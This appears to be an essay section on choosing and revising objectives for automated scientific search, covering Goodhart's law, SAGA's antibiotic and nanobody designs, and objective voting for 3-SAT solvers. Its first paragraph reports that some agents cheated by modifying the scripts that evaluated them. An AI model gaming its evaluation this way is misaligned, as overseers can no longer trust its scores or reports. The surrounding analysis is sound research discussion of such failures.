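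A program that creates its own candidates can raise its score by exploiting errors in how they are scored. Suppose one kind of change to a molecule adds 1 to both its real and its predicted antibacterial activity, while another adds 2 to the prediction but subtracts 1 from the real activity. A program that maximizes the prediction will choose the second kind, and after three changes the molecule's predicted activity has risen by 6 while its real activity has fallen by 3. Agents with enough freedom may also alter the scoring. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents in early experiments with fewer restrictions cheated by modifying the scripts that evaluated them.

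### Objectives that change during the search

One response is to revise the objective when its faults become visible. Du and colleagues built SAGA, the system used in the antibiotic searches mentioned at the start, which does this in two loops. The inner loop looks for designs that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, language models examine the best designs, describe their flaws, propose new objectives and write programs to calculate them. The inner loop then runs again. Scientists can approve every new objective, comment only on the analysis, or leave the whole process to the system.

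With its objectives fixed, SAGA over-optimised predicted antibiotic activity. The full version, which could change its objectives, detected that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions and that many of its best molecules contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. It therefore added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness. In another task, designing a process to separate butanol from water, a program rewarded only for purity included equipment in its designs that did not improve the separation. SAGA added objectives such as cost, which discouraged the useless equipment.

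Du and colleagues then made 28 of the full system's molecules and tested them on *E. coli*. Four reduced the bacteria's growth by more than 80 per cent when combined with a compound that makes the outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to human cells at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. It is chemically unlike known antibiotics, which makes it a useful starting point, but it isn't yet potent enough to be a drug. The laboratory results don't show that revising the objectives led to better antibiotics, because no molecules from the fixed version were made and tested for comparison.

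A test of nanobodies, small antibody fragments, gives more direct evidence about the objectives. The researchers tested 24, and three attached to the intended target. The combined score SAGA developed distinguished these three from the rest better than chance (p = 0.03), while none of the individual measures did so reliably. With only three successes, the combined score's advantage could still be luck.

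Du and colleagues evaluated the final designs with measures that they had withheld from SAGA while it was running. This is sensible because a search can't directly optimize a measure it isn't given. But SAGA sometimes invented an objective close to a withheld one, as it did with drug-likeness, so the evaluation partly tests how well language models predict what scientists will check.

Even in SAGA, scientists set a fixed overall goal in words and usually decide what kind of thing the system will design. SAGA can add the objective that an antibiotic should survive in the body, but it can't switch to designing a vaccine, even if that would be a better way to fight the disease. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a program must also be able to calculate the objectives.

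### A vote among 42 objectives

Zhang and colleagues kept many objectives and combined them by voting. Their system searched for better ways to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solver has to find values for the variables that meet every condition. Language models wrote both the solvers and new objectives for ranking them. By the end, the system's archive held 414 solvers and 42 objectives.

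1. Each objective ranks all the solvers.
2. The system compares every pair of objectives and measures how similar their rankings are, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
3. Each objective gets a weight equal to its median similarity to the others, or zero if that is negative. The weight shrinks by a tenth for every round since the objective was created.
4. A solver's overall score is the weighted average of its ranks.

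An objective from three rounds ago with a median similarity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58, while a new one with a similarity of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. A supervising language model can also raise or lower these weights.

A vote across many measures might reduce the problem described by Goodhart's law if their errors are independent. Suppose there are 42 such measures, and each one's error varies as much as true worth does. If worth and errors follow bell curves, a solver that averages 4 across the measures has an expected worth of about 3.9, compared with 2 if there were only one measure. But if all 42 measures make the same error, the expected worth is still 2. In the experiment, a group of 23 correlated objectives held 74 per cent of the weight before the supervising model's adjustments. These objectives may have been correlated because they measured worth accurately,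 or because the same language model wrote most of them and introduced the same errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

The vote did correct one clear mistake. An objective designed by experts estimated how a solver would do on large puzzles from its results on smaller ones. It ranked one solver second, although nobody had tested that solver on puzzles with more than 320 variables, and placed it above a solver that had already handled 1,810. The vote ranked the less-tested solver 172nd.

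The researchers compared ways of guiding the search by restarting it from a solver that could handle 453 variables. The table gives the largest puzzle size at which at least one solver completed more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget.

| What guided the search | Largest size solved | New solvers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 1,280 | 166 |
| Vote without the supervising model | 905 | 166 |
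| Fixed expert objective, first run | 2,560 | 166 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 | 166 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 453 | 62 |

The fixed expert objective did twice as well as the vote in one run and half as well in the other. Two runs of the expert objective and one of the vote are too few to show which is better on average or more reliable. The expert objective was also one of the voters, so it may have contributed to the vote's success. The objective in the last row failed more obviously. Once a solver could complete the 320-variable puzzles, that objective had nothing left to reward, and the search made no progress in puzzle size.

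Zhang and colleagues chose the measure for this comparison, the largest puzzle size solved, by hand. It is a reasonable choice because they wanted solvers for large puzzles, but it is a single fixed measure, and a different one could favour a different solver. On 1,810-variable puzzles like those used in the search, the top solver from the vote typically needed about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for a tuned version of the original. On 640-variable puzzles generated in another way, it needed about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original.

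### Judging one objective by another

Anyone who says that one objective is better than another needs a standard for comparing them. If that standard is another objective, it needs justifying too, and so does whatever justifies it. Zhang and colleagues recognise this regress, writing that optimising the objective itself only moves the problem of specifying and gaming it "up one level", so they use a vote. But the vote needs a rule for setting the weights, and they assume that objectives which agree with the majority deserve more influence.

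Revision can still be worthwhile despite the regress, because the higher standard may be more reliable than the one it corrects. The expert objective predicted how solvers would do on large puzzles, and running them on large puzzles tests that prediction. Growing *E. coli* in a laboratory tests a prediction of antibiotic activity in the same way. Such tests are too slow or expensive to apply to every candidate, which partly protects them from Goodhart's law. A search that tests 28 molecules in a laboratory has far fewer chances to find a flaw in the test than one that scores many thousands on a computer.

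Laboratory tests can show that a prediction of antibacterial activity is wrong, but not how much activity would justify a given risk of side effects. In psychology, researchers may not even know which quantity is worth predicting. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose a system that designs experiments, simulates people's behaviour and looks for theories to explain it. A language model would then score how interesting each result is, and the score would guide the next experiment. They warn that the language model might reward showy novelty, and that the system might learn to produce results that are merely strange.

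They therefore recommend several criteria, such as novelty, simplicity, robustness and the ability to explain different phenomena with the same mechanism. They leave open how to weigh these criteria and when a result counts as real progress. Kuhn found a very similar problem with the criteria scientists use. Jagadish and colleagues would leave people to choose the questions and decide what counts as an explanation.

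The regress also applies to human judgement. A scientist who changes her aim can be asked for a reason, and eventually she will rely on a judgement that she can't derive from anything further. That judgement may be mistaken, and a language model may point out a consideration she missed, as SAGA's models sometimes did. But when research is meant to serve people, what they want on reflection is part of what makes an objective right. A program can help them work out what they want, but it can't determine the right objective from its own scores alone.

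### What each design takes for granted

Methods of guiding automated research differ in how many of the four claims they depend on. The table lists what each method assumes when it is used to choose the best work.

| Design | Ranking claim | Specification claim | Search claim | Collection claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Only that passing is better than failing | For the property it checks | Only if its score guides the search | Only if it selects outputs one by one |
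| Weighted sum | For every pair | Someone knows the right weights | Only if the search follows the total | Only if the top totals fill the collection |
| Constraints | Only that acceptable is better than unacceptable | Someone knows the right limits | Only if they apply to early drafts | No, unless everything that passes is kept |
| Voting objectives | For every pair | The weighted majority is usually right | Only if the search follows the vote | Only if the top ranks fill the collection |
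| Learned judge | For every pair, if it gives scores | Past judgements apply to new work | Only if it trains or guides the generator | Only if it scores items separately |
| Human choice | No | No | No | No |

Someone who uses a weighted sum only to choose among finished papers doesn't assume the search claim. A program can also use an objective to guide its search without always following it. The search for puzzle solvers gave a bonus to designs that had produced few descendants, so it sometimes built on a solver that ranked below others. This method departs less from the objective than novelty search, which ignores the goal when choosing parents. SAGA's antibiotic search grouped similar molecules and chose from different groups, and its nanobody search rejected candidates too similar to ones already selected. In both searches, the researchers avoided relying entirely on the collection claim.

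Weighted sums, votes and learned scores all rank outputs, even those that are on a par. This may do little harm if an editor takes a second look at outputs with close scores. It matters more when a program trains on small score differences, because the program can then move steadily in a direction that nobody has a reason to prefer. A model trained on citations to judge research is also limited because all its examples come from the past.

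Constraints avoid some of these problems by requiring only enough of each quality. In its search for magnets, SAGA set an upper limit on a measure of supply risk, so that it wouldn't keep reducing that risk while other qualities got worse. Such a limit also weakens the effect of Goodhart's law, because a program gains nothing by exploiting errors in a measure once it has met the limit. But a toxicity limit excludes a molecule just above it, however effective, and admits a much less effective one just below it. If many candidates pass, someone also needs another way to choose among them.

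Human choice doesn't depend on any of the four claims. A person can leave two papers unranked, keep an unpromising draft because it suggests something else, or choose a paper for what it adds to the others. But the person must be able to recognise good work, which takes time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because a proper review takes an expert days. At that rate, reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take years of expert work, and having a person judge each candidate would make a search like AlphaEvolve's too slow to be practical. People can more easily choose the question at the start and compare the few results that pass automatic tests.
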